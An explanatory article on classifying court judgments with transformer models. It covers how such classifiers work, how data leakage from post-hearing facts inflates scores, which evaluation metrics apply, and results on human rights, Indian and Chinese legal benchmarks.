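# Classifying court judgments with transformer models: how accurate it is, how it fails, and how to validate it before use

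## How a transformer classifies a court judgment, and what its scores mean

Legal judgment prediction is a field of computer science in which researchers train software to label the text of a court case with an outcome, such as "appeal dismissed" or "violation of the right to a fair trial". Most recent systems use a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A law firm might use these labels to estimate a client's chances before filing, and a legal scholar might use them to collect the outcomes of a hundred thousand old judgments without reading them all.

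Published accuracy scores are hard to compare because they can measure different tasks. *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain* (Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues, 2017) reported 98.6% accuracy on rulings of the French Court of Cassation. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers and found accuracies of only 56% to 79% in the few studies whose input would have been available to a user before the ruling. Better software does not explain the gap, since the French system only counted words and word pairs. Its input came from the rulings themselves, with the verdict words deleted, and labelling such a text is a different task from predicting whether an appeal will succeed.

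*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic study to work from text alone. Its support vector machine, a simple classifier using word sequences and topics as input, averaged 79% accuracy on 584 judgments. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a transformer that represents each word based on the words around it, and by 2020 legal researchers were adapting the model to statutes, contracts and judgments.

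### One claim, three tasks

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguish three tasks that are usually all called "prediction": outcome identification, outcome-based judgement categorisation (outcome categorisation for short) and outcome forecasting.

A warehouse worker loses her job after a row over missing stock and brings a claim for unfair dismissal to an employment tribunal. On the claim form she writes that nobody asked for her side of the story. The employer replies that a manager interviewed her twice. After a hearing, the tribunal publishes its judgment. It sets out the facts, including that one short conversation took place and the manager kept no note of it. Then it applies the law and, at the end, announces that the claim succeeds.

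In outcome identification, the program receives the whole judgment and returns its outcome, such as "claimant wins". The judgment states the outcome, but the program has to find it in whatever words the judge used. This is useful when a court publishes thousands of judgments without an outcome field. In *Extracting Outcomes from Appellate Decisions in US State Courts*, Petrova, Armour and Lukasiewicz used a program of this kind to label 250,000 decisions as affirmed or reversed. Outcome identification can't help a worker before her hearing, because it needs the judgment as input.

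In outcome categorisation, the program receives only part of the judgment, typically the facts section, without the announcement at the end. The judge wrote that section after the hearing, and quite possibly after reaching a decision, so the task is less like prediction than it looks. The sentence about the missing note is a finding, and before the hearing there was only her word against the employer's. A judge who had sided with the employer might have left the note out. Such text can contain leakage, meaning information that reveals the outcome and that nobody would have when using the program in practice.

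Outcome forecasting means predicting the result from the claim form and the employer's reply, as they stand the day before the hearing. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues count a task as forecasting only if its input predates the decision. Training on judgments up to 2013 and testing on those from 2014 onwards is still categorising, because the test texts come from finished judgments. For this reason, they count earlier work by members of their own group as classification.

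Aletras and colleagues, who had no access to the applications themselves, argued that the facts section could serve as a crude stand-in for what the parties knew before the judgment. This is reasonable for the European Court of Human Rights, because that court mostly takes its facts from national courts that have already heard the case, and the parties seldom dispute them. The argument is much weaker for a first-instance tribunal, whose main work is often to choose between two conflicting accounts of the facts.

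Some researchers still use the word "prediction". In *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a benchmark built from UK Employment Tribunal cases, Xie and colleagues defended it by saying they had removed explicit information about the outcome and kept only facts and claims. This stops a classifier from copying the verdict, but the judge's choice of what to record can still hint at the outcome, as with the missing note. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) reused fact summaries from that project and warned that subtle cues might remain in them. Medvedeva and McBride attribute part of the confusion to a difference in usage. In machine learning, "to predict" means to assign a label to an example that was not used in training, even if the event is over, whereas lawyers use the word for future events.

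The labels differ between studies too. The UK benchmark has four: claimant wins, claimant loses, claimant partly wins, and other. In criminal cases, the task is commonly to predict the applicable law article, the charge and the penalty, according to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022). *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) explains that because the length of a prison term is a number, systems estimate it by regression instead of choosing from a list. Scores on these tasks are not comparable with scores on a win-or-lose label.

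### From text to label

A BERT-type classifier follows the same steps for every task. In the worker's case, for example, the possible labels are win, lose and other.

Software first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces. In an example from *Toward Improving Attentive Neural Networks in Legal Text Processing* (2022), ordinary BERT splits "rescinded" into three pieces, while a version with a legal vocabulary splits it into just "rescind" and an ending. The software also puts a special marker, which stands for no word, before the first token. The model uses this marker at the end of the process.

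Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base-size model. This vector is the sum of three others, which represent the token, its position, and the segment of the input it belongs to. Twelve layers update these vectors in turn, mainly through an operation called attention. For every token, the layer computes a weight for each token in the text, makes the weights add up to one, and uses them to blend the vectors. "Dismissed" therefore starts with the same token vector in "the employer dismissed the claimant" and "the tribunal dismissed the claim", but ends up with quite different numbers, which helps a court classifier tell the two meanings apart. BERT blends in words from both the left and the right, while GPT-type models use only what came before.

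After the last layer, the classifier keeps just one vector, the one at the opening marker. By now that vector has taken in information from the whole text, and it serves as the summary. Call it C. The classification layer is a table of weights W with one row of 768 numbers per label. Multiplying C by each row gives one raw score z for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

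p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the raw scores are 1.2 for win, 2.0 for lose and −0.5 for other. Softmax converts them to 29.3%, 65.3% and 5.4%, so the classifier returns "lose". These are probabilities in the sense that they sum to 100%, but softmax does not guarantee that they are calibrated, i.e. that 65% of claims given a 65% score for "lose" actually fail.

The model's weights are set in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They hid 15% of the tokens and trained the network to fill the gaps and to tell whether one passage really followed another. Court outcomes enter only in fine-tuning, when the researcher feeds in labelled cases and measures the error on each as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In the example above, the error is 0.43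 if the worker in fact lost and 1.23 if she won. The training procedure then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over the whole set of cases a few times.

With three labels, the new classification layer has only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, and the other 110 million or so are already pretrained, so some thousands of labelled cases can be enough. However, Devlin and colleagues note that the summary vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning. To save computation, some researchers leave the encoder unchanged. Watson and colleagues, for example, froze a small encoder that others had trained to represent sentences, and fitted only a simple classifier on top.

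The labelled cases also need careful preparation. Watson and colleagues had 33,158 claims from 13,253 tribunal judgments. A large language model labelled 32,030 of them for training through outcome identification, extracting each outcome from the judgment, and a human expert labelled the remaining 1,128 for testing. Watson and colleagues also kept all claims from the same judgment on one side of the split. A judgment in their data settles two or three claims on average, so splitting the claims without regard to judgment would have tested the model on facts already in its training data.

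### Judgments that do not fit

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, well under two pages of ordinary print, because Devlin and colleagues trained position vectors for only 512 places. Raising the limit takes much more computation, because attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Each layer compares about 262,000 pairs for 512 tokens and 100 million for a judgment of 10,000 tokens.

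The crudest way to handle a long judgment is truncation, which keeps 512 tokens and discards the rest. The choice of tokens matters a good deal because a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights opens with the procedure and closes with the operative provisions, where the court announces the result. If those provisions haven't been removed, keeping the end of the judgment turns the task into outcome identification. If the beginning is kept, the classifier may get the procedural history and hardly any of the facts. Readers therefore need to know which part of the judgment a paper kept, not only that it truncated the input.

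A hierarchical model loses less information. It cuts the 10,000 tokens into twenty chunks, runs the encoder on each, and passes the twenty summary vectors to a second, smaller network, which merges them into one vector for the classification layer. However, the model never directly compares a word in chunk 3 with a word in chunk 17. If an employer's promise is in one and its breach in the other, the second network can connect them only if the two summary vectors keep the relevant details. A hierarchical model also needs more memory. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020), in *LEGAL-BERT*, report a fourfold increase for a hierarchical BERT on human rights cases.

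Models such as Longformer change the encoder itself by using sparse attention. Each token exchanges information with its neighbours, say 256 on either side, and with a few chosen tokens, such as the opening marker, that connect to the entire text. For a 10,000-token judgment, this means roughly 5 million pairs of tokens instead of the 100 million in full attention.

Another option is to shorten the text first. The fact summaries that Watson and colleagues used average 81 tokens, and the longest has 462, so they all fit within the limit. The classifier then depends entirely on what the summary includes, and a summary of a finished judgment reflects the judge's selection of facts.

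### Legal pretraining and prompted models

Wikipedia differs a lot from court judgments, so several groups have pretrained BERT on legal text. Chalkidis and colleagues collected 12 GB of it in English, including legislation, contracts, and US and European cases. They compared three versions of BERT: unchanged, with extra pretraining on the legal text, and trained from scratch on that text with a new vocabulary. Both legal versions generally did slightly better than the unchanged one. The gain was 0.8% on whether the human rights court found any violation, and 2.5% on the harder question of which articles the state had violated. A model with a third of the parameters did about as well on most of the datasets.

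Many researchers fine-tune BERT with the few settings that Devlin and colleagues suggested. Chalkidis and colleagues also found that some models were still undertrained after the recommended maximum of four passes through the data, and that searching a wider range of settings substantially improved ordinary BERT on most tasks. So when a study compares a carefully tuned legal model with an off-the-shelf BERT, part of the difference it reports may be due to tuning.

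A large language model can do the same job without fine-tuning. Watson and colleagues gave DeepSeek, an open-weight model, a short description of one claim and the summary of the facts, and instructed it to return exactly one of three words: win, lose or other. The zero-shot prompt contained only the instruction and the case. The few-shot prompt added five labelled examples, which covered all three outcomes and were the same every time. They set the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero.

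The examples influence the answer only as part of the input and do not change the model's weights. Because there is no classification layer, the model generates the label as text, and the user does not automatically get a probability with it. The model can also write out reasons. In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024), a study of Indian cases, language models were asked for explanations as well as outcomes, and people rated the results for clarity and linking. However, a fluent explanation does not change which of the three tasks the model is performing, which still depends on when the input was written.

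### What the scores measure

Suppose an appeal court decides 1,000 appeals, affirming the lower court in 780 and reversing it in 220, so the base rate of reversal is 22%. A program that always answers "affirm", without reading any of the cases, is right in 780 of them. Its accuracy, the share of all cases with the correct label, is 78%.

Suppose a trained model flags 166 appeals as reversals. Of these, 88 are reversals and 78 are affirmances. It misses the other 132 reversals and labels the remaining 702 affirmances correctly. Its accuracy is therefore 79% (790 of 1,000 appeals), one percentage point better than the program that labels every appeal an affirmance.

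Precision is the share of cases flagged as reversals that really are reversals, here 88 out of 166, or 53%. Recall is the share of real reversals that the model catches, here 88 out of 220, or 40%. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two outcomes' F1 scores, so the 220 reversals count for as much as the 780 affirmances.

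The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four counts at once. With reversals as the positive class, TP and TN are the reversals and affirmances that the model labels correctly, FP the false alarms and FN the misses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the trained model this is (88 × 702 − 78 × 132) / √(166 × 220 × 780 × 834), or 0.33. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. For the program that always affirms, the formula gives zero over zero, which by convention counts as 0.

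| | Accuracy | Precision (reversals) | Recall (reversals) | F1 (reversals) | F1 (affirmances) | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "affirm" | 78% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Trained model | 79% | 53% | 40% | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The trained model's usefulness depends on who is using it. An appeal that the model flags has a 53% chance of reversal, compared with 22% for appeals in general, which a lawyer would want to know. But the model also predicts failure for 132 appeals that went on to succeed, and an appellant who relied on it would have dropped a winning case. Lowering the probability at which the model raises a flag would catch more of those 132 but also produce more false alarms. No single score can determine where to set that probability.

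An average score can hide poor results on rare outcomes. In the six-outcome experiment of Şulea and colleagues, the two outcomes that their system handled worst account for 623 of about 126,000 rulings, so a system that got all of them wrong would lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy. Watson and colleagues chose macro-F1 for a similar reason, as only 11.7% of their claims ended in "other". *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) reports a much larger hidden failure. A leading model scored an F1 of 75 out of 100 on positive outcomes, which widen the reach of the law, but only 10 on negative ones, which narrow it. Random guessing would have scored higher on the negative outcomes.

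The mix of cases in the test set also matters. Aletras and colleagues picked equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50% on their data. Their 79% is therefore a much better result than 79% on the imaginary appeals. If the errors fell evenly on both outcomes, the MCC would be 0.58. But precision on a balanced test set does not carry over to a court with a different base rate. Among the 1,000 appeals, a classifier that is right 79% of the time on each outcome would correctly flag about 174 reversals and wrongly flag about 164 other appeals, so its precision would fall from 79% to 51%.

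## Experiments that read the outcome from the judgment itself

Outcome identification should be the easiest of the three tasks, because the verdict is somewhere in the text. In *Comparative Study on Judgment Text Clasification for Transformer Based Models* (2023), Stanley Kingston, Prassanth and colleagues at VIT Chennai in India tested it on only 200 judgments from Indian Kanoon, a free search site for Indian law. They read each judgment, copied out the paragraphs containing the court's ruling, and noted whether the petitioner (the party who brought the case) or the respondent had won. The classifier then had to name the winner from those paragraphs, with "ambiguous" as a third possible answer.

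They trained on 160 of the judgments and tested on the other 40. The comparison covered BERT, four close relatives of it (ALBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA), and FNet, which replaces attention with a fixed mathematical operation called a Fourier transform. Each of the six ran with four different activation functions, the small formulas that a network applies to its numbers inside each layer. That makes 24 configurations, and each went through the training data 100 times. Converted from accuracies into correct answers out of 40, the results were:

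| | GELU | ReLU | SiLU | GELU-New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 26 | 17 | 24 | 17 |
| BERT | 30 | 20 | 28 | 32 |
| ELECTRA | 29 | 32 | 32 | 34 |
| FNet | 28 | 30 | 25 | 26 |
| RoBERTa | 28 | 33 | 31 | 29 |
| XLNet | 34 | 32 | 30 | 33 |

XLNet and ELECTRA both reach the best accuracy, 0.85, and the worst is 0.425. Stanley Kingston and colleagues conclude that XLNet with GELU is the best choice. But in the standard software library, GELU-New is a faster approximation of GELU, and the two differ by less than a thousandth for any input. ALBERT still got 26 cases right with one and 17 with the other. Such a small difference in the formulas can hardly explain a gap of nine cases, so the gap almost certainly comes from chance in training. XLNet's lead over RoBERTa is much smaller than that, at one case.

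### What 34 right out of 40 supports

The 40 test judgments are a small sample of those that a user might want to classify. A Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit the observed score reasonably well. If a share p of n test cases is correct, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 40, this comes to 0.82 ± 0.11, or roughly 71% to 93%. The same 85% on 400 cases would give 81% to 88%.

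Even the range of 71% to 93% is too high, because Stanley Kingston and colleagues used the same 40 cases to choose the best model and to score it. If 24 models would each get 75% of all judgments right, any one of them would have about a 10% chance of scoring 34 or more on a test of 40. The chance that at least one of the 24 did so would be 91% if their errors were independent. In practice the errors overlap because all the models face the same cases. This makes the effect smaller, but it still raises the best score. The usual remedy is to choose the model on one set of cases and score it on another.

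Stanley Kingston and colleagues also do not report how many of the 200 petitioners won, so readers cannot tell how far 85% exceeds the score from always predicting the side that won more often.

### The 99% confidence figure

The abstract mentions a much higher number, a "confidence level up to 99%". The methods section lists confidence separately from accuracy, and it is almost certainly the softmax probability that the model assigns to the label it picks. With three labels, raw scores of 5.3, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 99%, whether or not the label is right. "Up to" means that 99% is the highest value, which may come from a single judgment.

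The reported losses rule out 99% as the model's usual confidence. Suppose XLNet had put 99% on its answer in all 40 cases and got six wrong. In each of the six, the correct label would have received at most 1%, which costs at least −ln(0.01) = 4.6. The average loss over the 40 cases would then be at least 0.70, but the reported figure is 0.416. (This assumes that the reported loss and accuracy come from the same point in training.)

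For every model, the validation loss (the loss on the 40 held-out cases) fell at first and then rose during training. Stanley Kingston and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of data, which is plausible. A network with 110 million weights can more or less memorise 160 examples, and further training makes it more confident, even in its mistakes. A wrong answer that gives the correct label a probability of 30% has a loss of 1.2, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6, so the loss can rise while the accuracy stays the same. This makes the softmax score a poor measure of confidence, and a later section covers better ones.

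### Larger studies

In *Pretrained Language Models v. Court Ruling Predictions*, Vaudaux, Bazzoli and colleagues (2023) effectively ran a controlled version of the experiment. They took 987 French appeal rulings on whether the children of separated parents should live with the mother (50% of cases), with the father (33%) or alternately with both. People with legal training marked every passage as facts, earlier judgment, reasons or decision, so the researchers could give the same models the rulings with or without the decision.

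Given only the decision passage, three French versions of BERT scored between 85% and 90%. A simple network that counted three-word phrases scored 89%, so the transformers had no real advantage. Appeal courts often write only that they confirm or overturn the first ruling, so the passage often doesn't show where the children will live. Adding the description of the earlier judgment raised the transformers' scores to between 92% and 96%, while the phrase counter dropped to 74%, probably because it could not connect "confirms" in one passage with "the mother" in another. The test set had about 197 cases, so the Wilson interval for the best score, 96%, runs from 92% to 98%.

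With only the facts and reasons as input, the transformers scored between 48% and 52%, about the same as always answering "mother". Lawyers and laypeople who read the same passages for 100 of the cases named the outcome correctly 89% to 96% of the time, so the passages did contain the information needed. A high score on text that includes the verdict is therefore no evidence that a model can follow a court's reasoning.

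Work on French legal costs also shows how well simple methods can do. French researchers trained classifiers on 1,994 appeal judgments to detect whether a judgment dealt with a claim under Article 700 of the code of civil procedure, which lets a court order one party to pay towards the other's costs. Detecting the claim is a first step towards finding out who won it. A keyword search doesn't work well, because clerks abbreviate the article in many ways and a judgment may mention a claim from an earlier stage of the case. On passages that lawyers had picked out as stating the claim, word-frequency classifiers reached about 98% accuracy and a transformer pretrained on French legal text about 99%. On whole judgments, the F1 scores of both fell below 0.70. In tests of 13 other kinds of claim on whole judgments, the word-frequency classifiers beat the transformer on eight and tied on three.

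Both French projects relied on lawyers to find the relevant passage first, as Stanley Kingston and colleagues did by hand. Östling, Sargeant and colleagues (2023), in *The Cambridge Law Corpus*, tried to automate that step for a collection of 258,146 UK cases. Lawyers marked the words that state the outcome in 638 cases, which were split into 388 for training, 100 for validation and 150 for testing. RoBERTa, fine-tuned to classify each token as part of the outcome or not, had an accuracy of 99.7% but an F1 of 0.185. A model that marks no tokens would have the same accuracy on a judgment where 30 of 10,000 tokens state the outcome.

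The outcome is hard to find in UK judgments. No convention governs how a judge words it, and in some cases several judges give separate speeches, so "I would dismiss these appeals" may come from a judge in the minority. Östling and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to quote the outcome, without any training examples. Its quotations often contained the right words along with many others. The word error rate was 3.4, meaning more than three wrong, missing or surplus words for each word in the lawyers' version. The annotators did not mind the extra text much, since surplus sentences are easier to deal with than a missing outcome.

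### Language models as coders

Since then, researchers have increasingly used large language models to find the outcome and label it in one step. In *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models*, Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek (2024) had GPT-4 read 260 UK tribunal judgments and give each outcome both in free text and as one of the four labels used in the UK tribunal benchmark. A legal expert found the free text right in 99.6% of cases and the label right in 91.2%, so most errors came from giving a correctly described outcome the wrong label.

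Of the 23 wrong labels, 16 were for claims the worker had withdrawn. GPT-4 labelled most withdrawals "claimant loses" but these 16 "other", and the expert counted the inconsistency as a mistake. When a worker won but received less money for being partly at fault, GPT-4 sometimes labelled the case a win and sometimes a partial win. Human coders would also need a rule for such cases.

Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, measured how much the labelling rules matter, although they extracted details of the offence and not the outcome. They ran GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, on 200 Slovak descriptions of drink-driving offences. The share of extracted values that matched the reference labels rose from 52% with their first instructions to 70% after they revised the definitions and categories. Agreement between the human annotators also rose, though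 practice may have helped them.

Knap and colleagues also ran the model twice with the same instructions. On whether the driver held a valid licence, the two runs agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but agreement with the reference labels was only 0.51. Some descriptions don't mention the licence, and the instructions have to specify whether to label those "valid". Comparing two runs doesn't require a lawyer, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

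*Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of language models on this kind of work. It turned two standard databases on the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts into 260 classification tasks, including how the court disposed of the case, and matched them to 24,916 opinions. The best commercial model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, was right 78% of the time. A much smaller open model, fine-tuned on the tasks, reached 87%, still below the rate at which human annotators agree with each other. On most of the ten tasks examined closely, a few hundred labelled examples were enough for a fine-tuned model to match or beat the commercial one. These averages include much harder questions than who won, such as the ideological direction of a ruling, so they probably understate accuracy on plain outcomes.

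Models can score higher on narrower questions. *Automated Mapping of Legal Criteria to the Texts of Adjudicatory Decisions* reports a best F1 of 0.97 for models that identified a decision's conclusion on each legal criterion, though on only 50 US veterans' disability appeals.

### What the labels are good for, and how errors distort statistics

The Chennai group wanted people to be able to learn who won without reading the whole judgment. Accuracy of around 90% may well be good enough for search and indexing. A lawyer who filters for successful petitioners loses a few minutes by opening a mislabelled judgment, but it is a more serious problem when the filter hides a case the petitioner won.

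Labels are also useful for court statistics. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues note that the official figures on employment tribunals are annual totals, prone to inaccuracies, with no detail on individual judgments. Their source collection holds 52,339 tribunal judgments. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that a research assistant can label dozens of documents an hour. At 30 an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to label the collection. A language model makes the count feasible, but nobody then reads the individual judgments, so the model's errors stay in the totals.

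Suppose that 104 of the 260 claimants, or 40%, lost under the rule that a withdrawal is a loss. Classifying the 16 withdrawals as "other" lowers the count to 88 and the loss rate to 34%, even if the model described every judgment correctly. The rule is open to argument, since some workers withdraw because the employer has agreed to pay them. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues think withdrawals should count as losses in research on whether tribunals enforce employment rights, but a lawyer estimating the chances at a hearing might leave them out. Readers therefore need to know the rule to interpret a published loss rate.

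Errors that are equally likely in every case can also bias an estimated success rate. If a tribunal upholds 10 claims in 100 and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both wins and losses, it finds 9.5 of the 10 wins and wrongly counts 4.5 of the 90 losses as wins, so the reported success rate is 14%. If a second tribunal has the same true rate of 10%, but its judges write in a style that cuts the classifier's accuracy to 85%, the reported rate is 8.5 + 13.5 = 22%. A researcher comparing the two would find an 8-point difference in success rates that came entirely from how the judgments were written.

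A researcher who knows the error rates can remove the bias. For the first tribunal, (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) gives the true 10%. This requires hand-coding a random sample from each tribunal, because an error rate from one doesn't carry over to the other. Hand-coding is also less consistent on some texts than on others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text coding in general, found that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that different language models coded alike, but 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Errors therefore tend to be concentrated in cases where the correct label is in doubt.

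Correcting the labels cannot restore cases missing from the collection. Östling and colleagues point out that UK courts have some discretion over which judgments they publish and may change their practice over time. Disputes that settle before a hearing may leave no judgment.

Labels from outcome identification also serve as ground truth in other experiments. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* uses a large language model to annotate about 19,000 tribunal cases. If that model labels withdrawals inconsistently, a classifier trained on its labels will learn the inconsistency and score higher for reproducing it on a test set from the same source.

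## Benchmark experiments on the facts section of judgments

Most studies of legal judgment prediction do outcome categorisation, usually with the same design. Researchers download published judgments, extract the facts section as input, and take the outcome from another part of the same document. They train a classifier on some of the cases and test it on the others.

The design became standard because its datasets are easy to build. Courts publish judgments but seldom the claim forms and briefs behind them. The judgments of one court also tend to share a layout, so a regular expression (a search pattern) can find both the facts and the outcome, for example by matching a standard heading. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) labelled 2,676,075 Chinese criminal cases this way in *CAIL2018*.

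In 2022, *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* listed 31 datasets in six languages, including a Swiss one whose error rates are covered in a later section. The survey defines "facts" as the admissible facts the judge has summarised from the evidence, so by definition the input in these datasets was written after the hearing.

### Human rights cases

Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, collected about 11,500 cases of the European Court of Human Rights. Each case is labeled with the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that the state violated, if any. They used cases from 1959 to 2013 for training and tuning, and 2,998 cases from 2014 to 2018 for testing. Half of the training cases were violations, compared with 66% of the test cases, which is roughly the court's own share. A program that always answers "violation"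 therefore scores a macro-F1 of 39.7 out of 100 on the test set.

The facts of a test case average 2,588 words, far beyond BERT's limit, so Chalkidis and colleagues built a hierarchical BERT that treats each paragraph as one chunk. It reached a macro-F1 of 82.0 in predicting whether the state had violated any article. A support vector machine that counted word sequences scored 71.8, and an older hierarchical network without BERT's pretraining scored 80.5. The older network thus achieved most of the ten-point gain over word counts without a transformer.

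Naming the violated articles was much harder. The best micro-F1 was 60.0, compared with 50.4 for the word counts. Micro-F1 pools the hits and errors of all labels before computing F1, so common articles dominate it. Of the 66 articles and protocols, 45 never occur in the training data. Another 11 occur in fewer than 50 training cases, and the hierarchical BERT found only 5% of the violations of those 11.

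Chalkidis and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on who was involved in a case. In a police violence case, one network gave high attention weights to "concussion" and "bruises", but also to the city of Kharkiv and its police station. The researchers used software to replace names and similar expressions with tags for their type (such as LOCATION), then retrained and retested the models on the altered text. The hierarchical BERT's score fell from 82.0 to 80.1, and the other working models lost less than a point each.

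Scores varied by about one point between training runs, so the 1.9-point drop is probably real. Chalkidis and colleagues took it as a sign of possible bias. However, name-recognition software usually tags dates, durations and sums of money as well. If it did so here, the altered text also lost legally relevant facts, such as how long someone spent in detention. Pronouns stayed in, so the text could still reveal an applicant's gender. Most of the score did not depend on names, but the model may still have relied on other shortcuts.

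### The same court in LexGLUE

Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021), in *LexGLUE*, combined seven English legal datasets into one benchmark. Its human rights part has 9,000 training cases from 2001 to 2016, 1,000 for tuning, and 1,000 test cases from 2017 to 2019. It keeps only ten articles, chosen because a state can violate them and because a violation depends on the facts. In Task A the model names the articles that the state violated, and in Task B those that the applicant alleged it had violated. The scores, out of 100, were:

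| | Violated, micro-F1 | Violated, macro-F1 | Alleged, micro-F1 | Alleged, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a support vector machine | 62.6 | 48.9 | 73.0 | 63.8 |
| BERT (hierarchical) | 71.2 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 73.4 |
| Legal-BERT (hierarchical) | 70.0 | 64.0 | 80.4 | 74.7 |
| Longformer | 69.9 | 64.7 | 79.4 | 71.7 |

All three transformers clearly beat the word-count baseline, but the differences among the transformers are small for a test of 1,000 cases. The micro-F1 of 71.2 does not show progress over the 60.0 from 2019, because the newer task has far fewer articles and different test cases.

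Task A tests both whether a model can tell which articles a case concerns and whether it can tell if the state violated them. A model that links an account of a beating in custody to Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, already has a good part of the answer. A lawyer with a pending case would know the articles from the application and would only want to know whether the state will lose. The Task A score doesn't show how well a model predicts that.

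LexGLUE also casts doubt on the explanation for BERT's failure in the 2019 experiment. There, an ordinary BERT that received only the start of each case had a macro-recall of exactly 50%, which is what a model gets by giving every case the same label. Chalkidis and colleagues blamed the truncation, but in preliminary tests for LexGLUE, truncation lowered BERT's score on Task A by only 12.2%. The earlier failure probably had more to do with training.

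### Indian Supreme Court cases

*ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of about 35,000 judgments of the Supreme Court of India from 1947 to 2020. The larger version has 32,305 judgments for training, 994 for tuning and 1,517 for testing. The label is whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal, and an appeal counts as accepted if at least one claim succeeded.

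The input is the text of the judgment without the final decision, so it includes the court's discussion of the arguments as well as the facts. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) notes that the end of these documents is helpful for prediction. The end is also where a judge's reasoning approaches its conclusion.

The best model, a hierarchical one built on XLNet, was right in 78% of cases, compared with 94% for legal experts. The experts judged only 56 cases, but the small sample does not explain the gap, because the Wilson interval for their accuracy is about 85% to 98%. Since the experts could also read the court's reasoning, the 94% does not measure how well lawyers forecast outcomes. Researchers still use the dataset, ILDC. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes it as the standard Indian benchmark, and *Vichara* (2026) tested a language-model system on the same 56 cases and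 on 3,044 from a newer dataset.

*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* aims to use only the information available when a case comes before the judges, but its input still comes from finished ILDC judgments. A classifier picked out the sentences describing facts, statutes, precedents, the lower court's ruling and the parties' arguments, and the models received different combinations of them. The facts are therefore the court's own account, and the precedents are the ones the court chose to cite. The task is still outcome categorisation, although on narrower input than before.

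With the facts alone, a hierarchical model based on InLegalBERT, a BERT pretrained on Indian legal text, reached an F1 of 0.64. Two language models that were only prompted, both now old, scored higher, with 0.68 for Llama-2-70b and 0.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding statutes and precedents raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 only from 0.695 to 0.696, although the study concludes that they significantly improve predictions. Its F1 rose to 0.72 with the lower court's ruling and 0.74 with the arguments. InLegalBERT received none of this additional information, so its score is comparable only with the other two models' facts-only scores.

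*NyayaRAG* (2025) changes one part of this set-up by having the system search for precedents itself, which removes the hint in the court's own choice of citations.

*Falkor-IRAC* cites an F1 of about 90% for INLegalLlama, a Llama model with extra pretraining on Indian legal documents. This isn't directly comparable with the 78% on ILDC, because INLegalLlama's developers published the model with a new dataset.

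### Chinese criminal cases

Xiao and colleagues started from 5.7 million criminal documents on the website of China's Supreme People's Court. They kept judgments with a single defendant and dropped charges and law articles with fewer than 30 cases. The remaining cases cover 202 charges and 183 articles of criminal law. A model has to predict the relevant articles, the charge and the prison term from the facts. The charge is the offence the court convicted the defendant of, so the task does not include deciding whether the defendant was guilty.

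The cases were split at random, with 1.7 million for training and 965,219 for testing. A convolutional network, an older type of neural network that detects short word patterns, named the right charge in 97.6% of the test cases, but its macro-recall, the share of each charge's cases that it found, averaged over all charges, was only 21.4%. The ten most common charges make up 79% of the cases and the ten rarest 0.12%, so the rare ones barely affect accuracy. A support vector machine using word counts had a lower accuracy, 94.0%, but a much higher macro-recall, 56.2%.

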